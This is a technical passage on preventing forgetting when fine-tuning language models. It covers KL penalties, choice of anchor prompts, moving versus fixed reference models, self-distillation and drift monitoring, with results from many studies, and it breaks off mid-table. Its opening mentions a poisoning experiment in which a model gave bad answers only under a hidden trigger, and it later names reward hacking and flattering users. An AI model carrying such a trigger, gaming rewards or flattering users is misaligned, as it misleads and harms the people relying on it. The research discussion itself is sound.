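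The poisoned-recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues had a trigger of this kind. The model gave bad answers when a bored user was on a fishing trip, but not when the user was simply bored. A developer could make L smaller by defining a distance that puts prompts with the trigger far from prompts without it. But the prompts with the trigger would then be far from every anchor that lacks it, so the distance term would be large. The developer would also have to know the trigger to define the distance.

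### Rare behaviours and random anchors

Suppose that 1% of users' prompts call for a particular behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. A developer who draws 200 anchors at random from those prompts can expect two that call for it. The probability of drawing none is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

and the probability of drawing at most one is 0.40. If the old model had 50 behaviours this rare, a random set of 200 anchors would miss about seven of them on average.

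If a behaviour appears in a fraction f of prompts, n random anchors will miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. To reduce this probability to 5%, the developer needs about 3/f anchors, which means 300 for a behaviour that appears in 1% of prompts and 3,000 for one that appears in 0.1%.

A model may still forget a behaviour that the anchor set includes. If only two of 200 anchors cover refusals, for example, they barely affect the average. Even if the refusal rate on both fell from 90% to 8%, the penalty could rise by as little as 0.02 nats, which the gain on the new task may easily outweigh.

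These calculations also assume that the developer can sample from the prompts users will send. Often the developer has only old training examples and public benchmarks, which may not cover some behaviours at all.

### A model that translates well but ignores instructions

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a penalty can miss when the developer computes it on the wrong text. The study compared eleven ways of limiting forgetting in Llama models. One was a KL penalty towards the frozen original model, computed only on the translation inputs. Others included elastic weight consolidation, LoRA, mixing in general instruction examples, and averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models.

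In one experiment, plain fine-tuning of a model with 1 billion weights on about a million pairs of Amharic and English sentences raised its translation quality on COMET, an automatic measure, from 45.6 to 71.5. But the model's average on eight tests of general ability, including mathematics, coding and following instructions, fell from 44.9 to 38.6. With the KL penalty the average was 39.7, so the penalty prevented only 1.1 of the 6.3 points of loss. It prevented 1.8 of 8.1 points when the model learned to translate from Arabic, and 0.4 of 7.0 points for Spanish.

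These figures are for the λ with the best combined score for translation and general ability. Other values of λ did not solve the problem. For almost every setting of the other methods, including the KL penalty, some setting of elastic weight consolidation gave both better translations and a higher general score. In the Amharic experiment, the best setting of elastic weight consolidation kept the general score at 42.4.

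However, Scholz and colleagues gave elastic weight consolidation better information about what to keep. They estimated which weights mattered from a separate collection of general instructions, but applied the KL penalty only to translation prompts. They did not test a KL penalty on the general instructions, so their results are evidence against relying on the new task's inputs, not against penalising divergence in general. Riemer and colleagues got much better protection from a penalty on training inputs, but they used LoRA and 1,000 examples per task, while Scholz and colleagues trained all the weights on a million examples.

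#### Losing control of formality

The researchers then moved to a model with 8 billion weights and trained it on a million examples of translation between Spanish and English, in both directions. They kept ten of the eleven methods, including the KL penalty, and dropped EWC-DR, a variant of elastic weight consolidation that had done worse than the original.

This time they also tested whether the model still followed instructions about how to translate, such as a request to use the formal or informal Spanish word for "you". The table shows the general score and the percentage of translations into Spanish that had the requested formality, counting only those the scoring program could classify.

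| Method | General score | Correct formality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.8 | 86.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| KL penalty on translation inputs | 57.8 | 56.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65.1 | 55.5 |
| Selective projection decay | 60.2 | 72.0 |
| Formality examples, same wording as the test | 61.6 | 95.5 |
| Formality examples, different wording | 62.0 | 53.8 |

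A model that ignored the request and gave the same translation either way would score about 50%. Elastic weight consolidation left the model close to that level, although it lowered general ability by only 1.7 points. A developer who looked only at the general tests would have missed the loss. The KL penalty protected neither ability well. The researchers also tested control of grammatical gender and length, and the average over all three kinds of control fell from 71.1 to 32.3 with plain fine-tuning and to 32.1 with the KL penalty.

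Selective projection decay did better than the other methods that used no formality examples. It pulls a group of weights back towards their old values only when an update seems likely to increase the loss. Scholz and colleagues did not establish why this helped.

The fine-tuning prompts asked only for a translation, and a request for formality adds just a few words to such a prompt. The KL penalty therefore acted on text very similar to the text it needed to protect, so a failure of smoothness could explain the forgetting. But λ was only 0.05, and the model may also have moved a long way on the plain translation prompts. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

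#### Examples with one wording

Mixing in formality examples raised the formality score above its original level, but only when the examples used the same wording as the test. The test asked the model to translate "while maintaining a formal tone". When the examples instead asked for the "formal form of address", the score was 53.8%, slightly worse than after plain fine-tuning. The same happened with grammatical gender. The original model followed 51.5% of requests for a particular grammatical gender, and plain fine-tuning reduced this to 17.8%. Adding gender examples raised it to 77.9% when they used the test's wording, but left it at 17.5% when they used a different one.

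Examples of one kind of control did not protect another either. With gender examples in the mix, the formality score was 53.7%.

These were ordinary training examples with fixed answers. An anchor penalty might generalise better, because the original model already follows both wordings and the penalty only has to preserve that behaviour. But nobody has tested this on the same task, and the results are a good reason to include several wordings of each important instruction in the anchor set.

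### Fewer anchors, and anchors from one task

Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) directly varied the number of anchors in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*. Their method, CPLUS, uses the anchors to gate weight updates rather than to penalise KL divergence. The optimiser computes a change to every weight from the new data alone. CPLUS then multiplies each change by the slope of the loss on the old examples with respect to that weight. If the product is positive, the change is likely to raise the old loss, so CPLUS scales it down, using a running average of its recent gating decisions for that weight.

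In one experiment, Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights on questions it had answered wrongly in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They then retested it on the 418 questions it had originally answered correctly, from which they also drew the anchors. As they reduced the number of anchors from 418 to four, the model kept fewer correct answers, both with ordinary replay and with Collaborative Parameter Learning (CPL), an earlier gating method that relies on anchors alone.

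Part of this decline occurs because the score includes the anchors. With 418 anchors, every old question used for testing is also used in training. With 128, the anchors make up 31% of the score, so a model that retained all of them but only 60% of the other questions would still score 72%. With four or eight, they make up at most 2% of the score, so comparisons between methods at these small numbers are more reliable than the slope of the curve.

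Anchors from a single task also failed to protect other tasks. After training on CommonsenseQA, models trained with CPL scored lower than the original on four of five other benchmarks. CPLUS kept the scores near or above their original level on all five, partly by adding questions that the original model had generated.

With CPLUS, the average score on other benchmarks rose slightly, by 1.15 points after training on science questions, 0.88 after training on a broad knowledge test and 0.14 after training on medical questions. But plain fine-tuning on the broad knowledge test did 0.02 points better than CPLUS, so there was not always much forgetting on other benchmarks to prevent.

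### Choosing anchors deliberately

A developer can avoid some of the risks of random sampling by using stratified sampling, which divides old prompts into kinds and takes a fixed number from each. With 200 anchors and 20 kinds of prompt, each kind gets ten anchors, even a kind that makes up only 1% of use.

Li and colleagues balanced their anchors across tasks and, in the experiments on learning facts, across the individual facts. Their smallest set had four prompts per old task, one for each fact. It led to slightly less forgetting than 64 prompts per task, with the loss on earlier tasks rising by 0.228 instead of 0.257, and by 0.291 instead of 0.293 when the tasks were in reverse order. However, the model learned the last task less well in the reverse order, and each figure comes from a single run. Four prompts can be enough when there are four facts to keep and the developer knows what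 they are, but nobody has a complete list of what a general assistant can do.

Stratified sampling also gives rare kinds of prompt more weight than they have in use, so the average change on the anchors no longer estimates the average change for users. The extra weight may be acceptable for refusals of dangerous requests, which are important despite being rare.

#### Sensitive examples

Another approach is that of Pan and colleagues, who anchored image classifiers on cases near the boundary between classes. A short calculation shows why it can help. If a model gives one of two answers a probability p, shifting the difference between their logits by a small amount s produces a KL divergence of about

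½ p(1 − p) s²

This is 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. The same shift in logits therefore leads to a much larger penalty on an uncertain case.

On a series of photograph-classification tasks, ten examples chosen this way gave an average accuracy of 70%, compared with 45% for ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the sets grew. With 200 examples on the shuffled-digit tasks, careful selection gave 94.9% and random selection 94.6%.

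Ranking anchor prompts by how close they are to the model's decision boundary may work badly for language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time is far from the boundary, so that prompt would rank low, even though a developer would very much want to keep the refusal. Many positions where a language model is uncertain, and therefore near the boundary, involve only a choice between similar words.

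#### Questions the old model got wrong

Whether the original model answered an anchor correctly also matters. Cho and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion-weight model on medical questions, with eight CommonsenseQA questions and their correct answers as anchors, then tested it on the remaining CommonsenseQA questions. When the original model had answered all eight anchors correctly, the trained model kept 83.5% of the original's correct answers and corrected 13.4% of its mistakes. When the original had answered all eight wrongly, the trained model kept 80.9% and corrected 23.5%. Overall accuracy was higher with the wrongly answered anchors, at 45.4% compared with 40.2%, though this was a single run.

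An anchor penalty would not produce this improvement, because it also preserves the reference model's mistakes. If correct answers are available, it makes sense to check the reference model's answers against them before choosing anchors for a KL penalty.

### Letting the model write the anchors

When no old data are available, the original model can write text for the comparison. Bansal and Sanghavi sample from it without a prompt, on the theory that such samples represent everything the model has learned. The chain rule shows what this does and does not cover. If a text consists of a prompt x followed by an answer, the forward KL over whole texts is

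KL(prompts) + Σ_x p(x) KL( p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x) )

Here KL(prompts) is the divergence between the two models' distributions over prompts, and p(x) is the probability that the reference model would write the prompt x unprompted. A prompt that users send often but the reference model rarely writes therefore gets little weight. If a request for a formal Spanish translation appears in one unprompted text in 100,000, a collection of 40,000 such texts has a 67% chance of containing no such request.

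Unprompted text did work well on broad tests. In the mathematics experiment with OLMo-1B, plain fine-tuning lowered the average on the old tests from 29.5 to 23.6. Adding one unprompted text per mathematics example kept the average at 27.4, while adding as many passages from OLMo's real pretraining data kept it at only 24.7. The mathematics score was also higher with the unprompted text, at 26.0% compared with 15.1%. One unprompted text for every ten mathematics examples was enough, giving an average of 27.6 on the old tests and a mathematics score of 28.4%.

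Most of the advantage of generated text over real pretraining data comes from one test, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The original model scored 25.6 on it. The score fell to 10.7 with pretraining data, but only to 23.2 with the best amount of generated text. On eight tests of common sense, the averages were almost equal (46.7 and 47.0), so the experiment does not show that generated text represents old abilities better in general.

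Protection was also uneven in the reasoning model that Bansal and Sanghavi trained on medical questions. The model used the word "Wait", which signals that it is reconsidering a step, 4.9 times per answer before training, 2.4 times after plain fine-tuning and 4.2 times after fine-tuning with text generated without a prompt. Its mathematics score fell from 84.0 to 81.8 with plain fine-tuning but rose to 84.6 with the generated text. On difficult science questions, its score fell from 49.0 to 43.4 with plain fine-tuning and to 44.4 with the generated text, which prevented less than a fifth of the loss.

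#### New questions based on a few old ones

CPLUS generates text closer to the behaviour it needs to keep. It shows the frozen model two anchors as examples and has it write a new question of the same kind. In the reported multiple-choice experiments, the prompt also included one of 24 broad topics. The frozen model then answers the question, and CPLUS records the answer. CPLUS discards duplicates and badly formed questions, and repeats the process until it has 512 of these self-probes.

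In a single run with eight anchors on CommonsenseQA, the model kept 55.1% of its correct answers when the gate used only the anchors, 71.5% when it used only self-probes, and 80.0% when it used both. Copied test questions are unlikely to explain the gain, because Cho and colleagues checked three sets totalling 1,536 self-probes and found only one that exactly matched any of 1,096 evaluation questions.

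The same self-probes protected fewer correct answers when Cho and colleagues used them as replay data. They argue that replay trains the model to repeat the frozen model's mistakes, whereas a gate can only slow down changes that come from the new data. A KL penalty falls between the two, since it preserves those mistakes but acts only once the models have diverged. CPLUS also kept more correct answers than a method that matches the frozen model's output distributions. But that method apparently used only the eight anchors, so the comparison doesn't show how well a KL penalty on self-probes would do.

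Self-probes are still limited by the examples the model is shown when it writes them. A model shown two questions about everyday knowledge is unlikely to write a request for a formal translation. Adding topics to the prompt should increase variety, but it did not consistently improve retention in a single-run test. The approach may also depend on how well the model writes questions. With four or eight anchors, CPLUS prevented 46.6% of the forgetting caused by plain fine-tuning in the 0.6-billion-weight model and 69.4% in the 4-billion-weight model. Better self-probes are one possible reason, though the larger model also forgot less to begin with.

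### Searching for the largest differences

*Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning* (Xia, Tong and colleagues) introduces ALER, which searches during training for inputs on which the current and frozen models differ most. It then trains the current model to match the frozen one on those inputs. ALER needs no old data. The methods described so far choose text without looking at what the new training has changed.

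The search uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model normally looks up for each token before processing it. A program can change embeddings by small amounts and follow the gradient, which it cannot do with tokens because they are discrete. ALER adjusts a small set of embeddings to increase the difference between the two models' logits, so it can find a change that a random set of prompts would probably miss. Xia and colleagues report that ALER balances old and new abilities better than representative earlier methods on two specialised fine-tuning datasets and six general benchmarks.

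This approach suits the problem of missing anchors because it searches for the worst changes instead of assuming that change is smooth. But the embeddings it finds may not correspond to any text a user could type, so part of the penalty may apply to differences that never affect anyone.

A large difference in logits can also be harmless. If a token has a probability of one in a billion and its logit rises by 5 while the others stay the same, its probability rises only to about 150 in a billion. That change would have little effect on a search based on KL divergence.

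An unrestricted search would also tend to find the new task's own prompts, where the two models are supposed to differ. Matching the frozen model on those prompts would undo the new learning. Xia and colleagues report that ALER preserves adaptation to the new field, but a developer using a similar search on another task should check whether it prevents intended changes. Because the search follows gradients, it may also miss a behaviour that appears only with an unusual combination of words.

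### Why training anchors cannot serve as the test

After training, a low divergence on the anchors shows that the penalty has done its job on those anchors. It is not an estimate of forgetting on other prompts. Li and colleagues give a formula that makes the difference clear. Suppose one measures a quantity between 0 and B on m independent samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average is within

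B √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

of its true value. For a yes-or-no behaviour measured on 1,000 prompts, that is 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. For 200 prompts it is 9.6 points.

The formula applies only if the model was fixed before anyone drew the samples. Training on the anchors violates this condition because it adjusts the weights to limit change on those particular prompts. A model could match the reference on all 200 anchors and behave differently everywhere else, and the formula would then wrongly put its average change elsewhere below 10 points.

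Divergence from the reference model needs to be measured on prompts that played no part in training. If it is 0.001 nats on the anchors and 0.05 nats on new prompts from the same source, the model has fitted the anchors without preserving the wider behaviour. More anchors might help. If the divergence is low on both but an old ability has still declined, the test prompts may fail to cover the same behaviour as the anchors, or a few important changes may be lost in the average.

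New prompts from the same source are not always different enough to reveal forgetting. In the translation study, the test sentences were separate from the added formality examples, yet the model scored 95.5% on formality control with the familiar instruction and 53.8% with a differently worded one. A developer who changed only the sentences could have concluded that the model had kept its control of formality. The developer also has to hold back some wordings of the instruction for testing and, for a general assistant, some whole kinds of task.

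Random test prompts, like random anchors, can miss rare behaviours. If 300 prompts reveal no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Important behaviours that users rarely call for therefore need their own tests, with enough prompts for each. If a developer uses the results to adjust λ or adds the failed prompts to the anchor set, the next version of the model needs to be tested on new prompts.

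## When the reference model moves or goes out of date

A developer who updates a model every month has to decide whether to keep the same frozen reference model or replace it with newer versions. Keeping an old one preserves its mistakes and outdated facts along with its abilities. If the developer keeps replacing it, a behaviour can fade gradually without the penalty ever becoming large.

### Four choices of reference

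| Reference | What the penalty protects | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, kept for good | What the original did on the anchor prompts, including its mistakes | Anything the model learns later |
| The model from the end of the previous stage | Old and new behaviour, as it stood at that point | Behaviour that fades a little in each stage |
| A running average of recent weights | Behaviour from the last few dozen or few hundred updates | Behaviour that fades slowly |
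| A blend of the original and the current model | The original's behaviour, but less strongly | Later learning, and more of the old behaviour |

Li and colleagues use the previous stage's model as the reference. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) does something similar without changing the model's weights. It trains small adjustments to the model's internal activations, and similar tasks share an adjustment. When training on a new task, a KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour close to what the shared adjustment already produced.

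A running average updates the reference weights after every training step:

θ_ref ← (1 − α) θ_ref + α θ

With α = 0.01, the original weights make up only 5% of the average after 300 updates. If the model's weights move steadily in one direction, the average follows about 100 updates behind. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which uses such an average in reinforcement learning, approximates the gradient of the KL penalty as the Fisher matrix times the difference between the current and reference weights. The strength of the pull therefore depends on how far the model has moved recently, so the penalty restrains fast changes but does little to resist slow ones, however far they eventually go.

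Blending is less of a departure from a fixed reference than it seems. Suppose that at every update the program forms the target (1 − α)p + αq from the original and current probabilities, and treats it as fixed. The gradient of the forward KL is then

q − [(1 − α)p + αq] = (1 − α)(q − p)

This is the ordinary gradient toward the original model, multiplied by 1 − α, so the blend has the same effect as a smaller λ. The same is true of the reverse KL if the program blends logits instead of probabilities. A blend has a different effect only if the program holds it fixed for many updates, or if the teacher's prompt contains information that the student's does not. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) is an example of the second case, and derives the logit blend as the best teacher within a chosen divergence of the initial one.

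### How small steps accumulate

In the earlier "No" and "Yes" example, the probability of "No" fell from 0.90 to 0.50, a divergence of 0.368 nats. Suppose the same fall happens over eight stages, and the developer replaces the reference after each one:

| Stage | Probability of "No" | KL from previous stage (nats) | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.037 |
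| 3 | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.006 | 0.116 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.006 | 0.168 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.226 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.293 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.368 |

No stage exceeds 0.011 nats, and the eight stages sum to only 0.053. The sum can be smaller than the divergence measured directly from start to end because KL divergence, unlike a true distance, does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so splitting a movement into more steps makes the sum smaller. With 80 steps of 0.005, the total would be about 0.0055 nats.

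Total variation distance does obey the triangle inequality, so it can limit the overall drift. If D_k is the KL divergence between whole answers in stage k, Pinsker's inequality gives

TV(original, model after T stages) ≤ Σ_k √(D_k/2)

For the eight stages above, the limit is 46 percentage points, and the actual change is 40. If a developer knows only that no stage exceeded 0.011 nats, the limit is 59 points after eight stages. After 14 it passes 100 points and no longer rules anything out. If the total change must be guaranteed not to exceed 10 points, a single stage may diverge by 0.02 nats per answer. With ten stages, each may diverge by only 0.0002 nats, because the allowance per stage is inversely proportional to the square of the number of stages.

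This is the worst case, in which every step goes in the same direction. Eight steps of 5 points in random directions would typically end about 14 points from the start. But stages with similar training data will tend to move the model in similar directions. For example, the new data might contain only a new behaviour on prompts where the original model showed only an old one. With a forward KL penalty of weight 9, the old behaviour keeps a 90% share after the first stage. The share stays at 90% however often the developer repeats the stage, as long as the original model remains the reference. But if the developer replaces the reference with the latest model after each stage, the share falls to 43% after eight stages and 10% after 22.

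A model can drift even without new training material. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers the model itself had written, and the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that the sampling noise of hard targets may be the cause, because the first updates move the model and the stored answers then no longer match it.

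#### Inherited errors

A reference model from the previous stage also passes on its own errors. Li and colleagues point out that it cannot restore what it has already lost. They show that the current model's error on an old task is at most the reference's error plus the change between the two models. Over successive stages, these errors can add up.

After the eighth stage in the example, the reference gives "No" a probability of 0.50. Returning to 0.90 would now incur a penalty of 0.511 nats, so the penalty discourages the repair. The anchor answers change too. If the reference now rarely produces a certain kind of answer, the answers it generates for the next stage will rarely include one.

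### When the original is out of date

Keeping the original model as the reference avoids this accumulation, but the penalty then also resists changes that the new training is meant to make. For example, if a country has elected a new prime minister since the original model was trained, and an anchor prompt asks for the prime minister's name, the penalty pushes the model towards the old answer. It would also make an unwanted habit, such as flattering the user, harder to remove.

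Removing that anchor prompt ends the direct conflict, but the reference's answers to other anchor prompts may still contain the old name, such as its answer to a request to draft a letter to the prime minister. The developer has to find and remove those prompts too, or correct the reference's answers to them.

The penalty also resists wanted changes more strongly as learning proceeds. For example, if the original model gave the correct token a probability of 0.1, λ = 1, and the penalty acts on the same position, then the new task pushes the token's logit up with strength 1 − q and the penalty pulls it down with strength q − 0.1, where q is the token's current probability. These strengths are 0.9 and 0 at the start, and 0.7 and 0.2 when q reaches 0.3. At q = 0.55 they are equal and learning stops.

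*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes this problem in long reinforcement learning runs, where the KL term increasingly dominates the loss and the updates shrink. To fix this, the paper periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and resets the optimiser's state. This let the model keep improving while the penalty still stabilised training.

### What resets do in reinforcement learning

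Each reset lets the model move further from the original reference. As shown earlier, the best possible model under a reverse KL penalty is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty's weight. If this model becomes the next reference, the same factor applies again. After T rounds, the result is the same as keeping the original reference and dividing β by T.

Suppose the original model shows a behaviour in 10% of its answers, these answers earn one unit more reward than the others, and β is 2. The behaviour rises to 15% with a fixed reference, and to 86% if the reference is reset after each of eight rounds.

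*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests whether resets do anything more than weaken the penalty. The researchers kept the original reference and divided β by the number of the round, which in theory leads to the same best model as resetting. This worked better than a constant β, but resets worked better still. They suggest that resets do better because a recent reference keeps the model near answers for which the reward model's scores are reliable. The comparison concerns reward, so it does not show that resets preserve old abilities.

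*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends against resetting the reference when the aim is to preserve the original model's abilities. In the runs it describes, reward rises steadily while divergence from the original keeps growing and scores on separate tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It advises keeping the original as the reference and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier. It describes resets every 100 steps or so as safe only if the algorithm is designed for a moving reference.

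The two recommendations serve different purposes. A recent reference is suitable for limiting how far each update moves the model, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes is a classical way to make reinforcement learning stable. Limiting the total change requires a fixed reference. A program could include both penalties, but it would have to store another model.

### Averaged teachers in self-distillation

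In self-distillation, the reference model both teaches the new task and limits how far the trained model changes. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer. The student sees only the question, writes its own answer, and learns to match the teacher's token distributions on that answer. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the reference model moves during training.

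They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on chemistry questions. Its average on six tests of earlier abilities fell from 65.5 to 53.4 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 64.5 with self-distillation, which also taught the new task slightly better. When they compared teachers, a frozen one gave stable training but a weaker final result, because it did not benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable, because small random changes fed back into the targets. The averaged teacher did best, but this comparison measured new learning, so it does not show that averaging caused the low forgetting.

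*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports similar results for programming problems, where the teacher sees feedback such as error messages. The model was Qwen3-8B, and the table shows its best accuracy in the first 90 steps:

| Teacher | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Current model | 36.1 |
| Frozen initial model | 48.8 |
| Running average (α = 0.01) | 49.3 |
| Blend of initial and current model (α = 0.01) | 50.6 |

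Most of the benefit came from not using the current model. Letting the teacher move slowly added at most 1.8 points.

#### Fast averages and periodic replacement

A faster running average can do real damage. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics with several kinds of teacher. Two of these teachers changed only every ten steps and stayed fixed in between. Moving the teacher 40% of the way to the student every ten steps takes it about as far as a running average with α = 0.05 would, so comparing the two isolates the effect of moving the teacher at every step.

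| Teacher | Competition mathematics | Logic puzzles | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7 | 81.6 | 67.4 |
| Frozen | 56.4 | 74.5 | 71.9 |
| Replaced by the student every 10 steps | 57.5 | 74.7 | 72.9 |
| Running average, α = 0.05 | 34.4 | 73.7 | 65.3 |
| Moved 40% toward the student every 10 steps | 55.0 | 73.5 | 71.8 |

The running average removed almost all the gain in competition mathematics, and the matched ten-step version restored it. However, the model lost 7 to 8 points on logic puzzles with every teacher in the table. How the teacher moved therefore strongly affected new learning but had little effect on this loss.

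Wang and colleagues then trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With the fast average, the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero. Even with a frozen teacher, the competition mathematics score fell from 56.4% to 34.4% by the end, and tool use ended at 9.9%, below the original model's 48.9%. The model trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, ended above the original model in every category. The results with either teacher are much worse than those of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, whose model learned three tasks in turn and kept its performance on each. The two studies used different tasks and different information in the teacher's prompt, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

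A feedback loop could explain the collapse. The student picks up an error from the teacher, averaging copies it back into the teacher, and the next updates reinforce it at every token. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues saw a mild version of the first step when students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." although their prompts contained no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly removed these phrases. Averaging slows such a loop, but *I-SDPO* (2026) points out that averaging cannot correct an error the teacher and student share.

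### Anchored Learning

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* proposes a method called Anchored Learning, in which the training target moves with the model. The program first fine-tunes a copy of the original in the ordinary way. This copy, s, has learned the new task but may have forgotten much else. Training then starts again from the original. At the beginning of round t, the program blends the current model q_t with s to form a target:

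a_t = (1 − α) q_t + α s

It holds this target fixed while the current model learns to match it on the new task's inputs, then forms the next target. The main experiments use α = 0.5 and five rounds, each with five passes through the data. The original model serves only as the starting point, and nothing pulls the current model back toward it, despite the name.

The blend limits how far each target is from the current model:

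KL(a_t‖q_t) ≤ α KL(s‖q_t)

This holds because a blend's divergence from the current model is at most the weighted average of its parts' divergences, and the current model's divergence from itself is zero. If the current model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and s gives it 0.5, the target gives it 0.7. The target's divergence from the current model is then 0.154 nats, below the limit of 0.255.

The program can also blend logits, as it does in the main experiments. The limit is then α/(1 − α) times KL(q_t‖s). Blending logits introduces new behaviour more gradually. If the current model gives an answer a probability of 0.1% and s gives it 90%, the target is 45% when blending probabilities but about 9% when blending logits. In the experiments, blending probabilities led to more learning and more forgetting than blending logits.

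#### A limit on each step but not on the total

If the model matches every target exactly and the program blends probabilities, the original model's share after T rounds is (1 − α)^T. With α = 0.5, that is about 3% after five rounds. The paper proves that the models converge to s, the model that forgot. A forward KL penalty with λ = 1 would produce the same sequence of models as α = 0.5 if the reference were reset after every round and s replaced the training labels.

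The limit on each step therefore cannot explain why Anchored Learning forgets less than plain fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that the proof covers only the new task's inputs. Two models can agree on those inputs and differ on others, and training gradually with soft targets may change the model's outputs on other prompts less. The model also does not have to match each target exactly.

#### Results against a fixed reference

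The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on artificial school mathematics (iGSM), medical calculations (MedCalc) and instruction following (IFEval), one task at a time. Each cell shows the score on the new task, followed by the average on six general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and programming:

| Method | iGSM / general | MedCalc / general | IFEval / general |
|---|---|---|---|
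| Before training | 18.4 / 57.1 | 13.3 / 57.1 | 39.8 / 57.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 / 1.7 | 57.4 / 2.6 | 69.4 / 51.6 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 60.6 / 11.9 | 35.6 / 9.2 | 50.4 / 52.2 |
| Low learning rate | 93.0 / 49.6 | 54.4 / 47.8 | 44.9 / 55.4 |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6 / 53.3 | 56.3 / 51.1 | 65.2 / 54.2 |

Anchored Learning beat the fixed reference on both new-task learning and general ability in all three tasks. But the fixed reference did surprisingly badly. It held back learning on iGSM and MedCalc, and the model still lost most of its general ability, whereas Riemer and colleagues prevented most forgetting with the same kind of penalty. The Anchored Learning paper reports only one penalty weight, λ = 0.2, and computes the penalty on the new task's inputs. Its results are therefore weak evidence against fixed references in general, and no evidence against separate anchor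 prompts.

Plain fine-tuning with a tenth of the usual learning rate is a stronger baseline. It accounts for most of the improvement on iGSM and MedCalc, where Anchored Learning kept another 3 to 4 points of general ability. On IFEval, Anchored Learning kept slightly less general ability but learned far more. Anchored Learning takes about 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

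Drift still accumulated when the model learned the three tasks in turn. With Anchored Learning, accuracy on iGSM fell from 93.6% just after the model learned it to 88.4% after the second task and 70.0% after the third. Accuracy on MedCalc fell from 51.2% to 29.7%. The low learning rate gave much lower final scores, 33.0% on iGSM and 15.7% on MedCalc, so Anchored Learning's smaller steps toward the target slowed the loss of accuracy but did not stop it.

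### Recovering lost behaviour from an earlier checkpoint

A developer who has saved the original model can also let the new training cause some forgetting and repair it afterwards. Thinking Machines tried this with an assistant for its own staff. It trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then measured knowledge of the documents and the ability to follow instructions:

| Model | Company knowledge (%) | Following instructions (%) |
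|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 model after repair | 41 | 83 |

The original model had written the answers in the chat data, so mixing them in was a form of replay. No mixture fully preserved instruction following, and neither did LoRA.

In the repair phase, the updated model answered prompts from a public chat collection, and a reverse KL loss on every token penalised divergence from the original model. This phase included no company documents. The updated model regained most of the lost ability, and its knowledge of the documents also rose. The original model's limited knowledge of the company did not matter because the loss compared the two models only on general chat. Thinking Machines suggests alternating between learning and repair to keep a model up to date.

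Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested the same repair after ordinary fine-tuning on three tasks. The figures are averages over six tests of earlier abilities:

| New task | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 65.5 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 56% |
| Using software tools | 65.5 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 81% |
| Medical questions | 65.5 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 45% |

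Scores on the new tasks changed by at most 0.2 points, but the recovery was uneven. After the chemistry training, the instruction-following score had fallen from 74.3 to 35.3, and the repair raised it only to 52.9. As with any anchor set, the general prompts may not have covered everything the model had lost, and longer training might have recovered more.

Developers can repair a lost ability only if they still have a model that has it. If they keep only the previous stage's model, they may have deleted the last good version by the time anyone notices the loss. They can store the original model at little cost compared with training, even if they use a later model as the reference in the penalty.

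### Monitoring against the original

The developer can also use the original model to measure drift without restraining it. In the eight-stage example, suppose the developer investigates any divergence above 0.05 nats. The divergence between each model and its predecessor would never exceed that threshold, but the divergence from the original would exceed it after the third stage, when the probability of "No" had fallen to 0.75.

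Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tested this kind of monitoring on models small enough to run on a laptop. They used LoRA to train three models with about a billion weights each on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task. The tasks were classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. After each task, they computed the reverse KL from the original model on a fixed set of prompts that they never used for training. Each cell shows this divergence in nats, followed by the average accuracy on all three tasks:

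| Model | After finance | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
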